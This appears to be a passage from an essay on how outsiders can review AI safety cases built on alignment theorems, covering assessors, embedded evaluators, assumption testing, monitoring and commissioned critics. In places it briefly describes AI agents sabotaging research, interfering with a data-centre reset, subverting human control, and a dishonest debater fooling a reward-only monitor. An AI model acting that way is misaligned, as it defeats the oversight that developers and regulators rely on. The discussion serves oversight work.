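| Status | Established in UK defence | Established in research | Pilots, from late 2026 |
| What they see | The safety case and project records | The paper | Internal models, records and staff, within limits |
| Proof | Can bring in a specialist | Yes, if time allows | Not a stated task |
| Formalisation | Yes, with the right expertise | Sometimes | Not a stated task |
| Fit to the system | Yes | Rarely | Well placed to check it |

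UK defence projects with serious safety risks have long used an independent safety assessor, also called an auditor, from outside the project team. The assessor examines the safety case and the work behind it and reports any shortcomings, while the project team stays responsible for safety. The assessor's job can include checking proofs. The Ministry of Defence's 1991 interim standard, which favoured formal proof for critical software, also called for an independent auditor.

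Independent review can fail, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft. According to the official review, QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. A regulator who saw only the signature would have been more confident than QinetiQ's checks justified. An assessor who can't follow a proof might also sign it off, and might be too embarrassed to admit they didn't understand it.

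Peer review costs a developer almost nothing, and the reviewers often know the mathematics well. But they usually work unpaid and to a deadline, and few ask whether a theorem fits a particular product. Most of the flawed cryptographic proofs that Koblitz and Menezes listed had passed review at leading conferences. Publication may be more useful than the review, because it lets other researchers look for mistakes the reviewers missed.

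### Do embedded evaluators cover theory?

In autumn 2026 AI companies began to give outside evaluators access to their internal systems. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now has employee-like access at Anthropic, and SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how to assess a model's capabilities and how tests can go wrong, and who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. These criteria are sensible, but an evaluator could meet them without being able to follow a proof about equilibria.

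OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subject as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The evaluators' own announcements are more specific:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can reveal this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
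- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Its staff can also read OpenAI's safety case documentation.

None of these stated scopes singles out theorems. Transluce's comes closest because it includes access to safety case documents, and its staff would presumably notice if one relied on a proof. Apollo's question about what training encourages is an experimental counterpart of the debate theorem, and the answer could support or undermine a claim about incentives. Theory would fit more naturally into two proposals. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, which could include "our training process provably produces honest models". GovAI's *Embedded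 Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends covering model alignment and the monitoring and security of AI agents, and publishing detailed reports at least quarterly.

METR's earlier reviews suggest that outside evaluators can judge an argument separately from its conclusion, as reviewing a theorem also requires. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that one of its models posed very little risk from automating research. However, METR's reviewers said they would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, changed their view. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

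The evaluators also work under restrictions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that the evidence had been redacted. Evidence that an alignment theorem's assumptions hold would mostly be details about training, which companies tend to keep confidential, so the public might learn that an evaluator was satisfied without learning why.

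Transluce's staff at OpenAI need the company's approval, and they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions. But Transluce takes no payment, can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise, though he praises the choice of evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier published principles for outside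 assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

Evaluators may also share the developer's blind spots. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

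Even fewer people work on debate. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem, is one of METR's reviewers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's case from the company's report alone, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. If a developer relied on a debate theorem, Barnes would be among the people best qualified to review it, but she also commented on a draft of the original debate safety case sketch. Such ties need not prevent disagreement, since she has publicly criticized the theorem's title. Still, a regulator would be wise to add a reviewer from outside this community, such as a game theorist or an aviation certifier, who might question assumptions that everyone in it shares.

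### Testing the assumption most likely to fail

Developers can save time by testing a theorem's most doubtful assumptions first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests ranking defeaters by how much they would damage the argument, how likely they are to be right, and how much work they would take to resolve.

Suppose one test takes two weeks and has a 50 per cent chance of refuting an assumption, and another takes eight weeks and has a 60 per cent chance. If the developer plans to stop at the first refutation, starting with the short test takes 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 weeks on average. Starting with the long test takes 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.8 weeks, even though that test is more likely to refute an assumption.

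For the debate safety case, an easy place to start would be trials in which people judge debates on questions with known answers. The assumption about exploration may be the weakest, but researchers would first have to invent a convincing test for it. The likely failure is that developers test only the assumptions that are easy to test and report the results as if they covered the rest.

Scientists routinely test a theory's assumptions, but no one is yet required to do so before citing an alignment theorem. The quality of the test also matters, because an experiment that departs from the theory as far as Guan and Hou's did can't settle whether an assumption holds.

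### Watching assumptions after deployment

Assumptions can also become false after a system is deployed. Buhl and colleagues point out that their research agent keeps training during deployment, so it may become more capable and find ways to sabotage research with fewer bad actions. It might also interfere with the reset of the data centre. In either case, the low-stakes assumption in the register could fail while the agent's measured error rate stayed the same.

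UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is a partial precedent. It calls for companies to track indicators tied to the claims in their safety cases. For example, a company whose safety case assumes that pedestrians rarely step out from behind parked vans would count how often they do. The standard is fairly new, and there is little public evidence on whether tracking these indicators prevents crashes.

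Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average reward as a simple indicator for debate. They argue that her reward will fall below a known threshold if she can't produce arguments that are stable and within her knowledge. But this works only if her opponent, Bob, is well trained. A weak Bob might let a dishonest Alice earn a high reward, and a company that monitored only her reward could then wrongly conclude that she was honest.

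Monitoring requires logs, staff and someone with the authority to stop the system. It often fails because people get used to alarms, or raise the threshold after the first few alarms. The company can guard against this by writing into the register, before deployment, what it will do if an indicator crosses its limit.

### Paying someone to argue that the system is unsafe

A company or regulator could also commission a second team to write the best case against the system. The team would have the same access as the people who wrote the safety case, and the decision-maker would read both documents. If the safety case relies on a theorem, the team's task might be to find the most plausible way the agent could cause harm even if the proof is correct.

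This proposal has a mixed history. Feakins and colleagues note that UK defence authorities considered "risk cases" and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, whereas some AI researchers want to review the two together. In research on group decisions, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups came up with more good solutions when a member really disagreed with the majority than when someone played devil's advocate. A company might therefore do better to hire known sceptics of the theorem than to assign the role of critic to whoever is free.

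This could cost nearly as much as a second safety case, so it makes sense mainly for systems that could do great harm. A team paid for each flaw may submit many trivial ones, and a team that depends on the developer for its next contract may withhold a serious one. A regulator or an independent board committee could reduce these problems by choosing the team and paying it a fixed fee.
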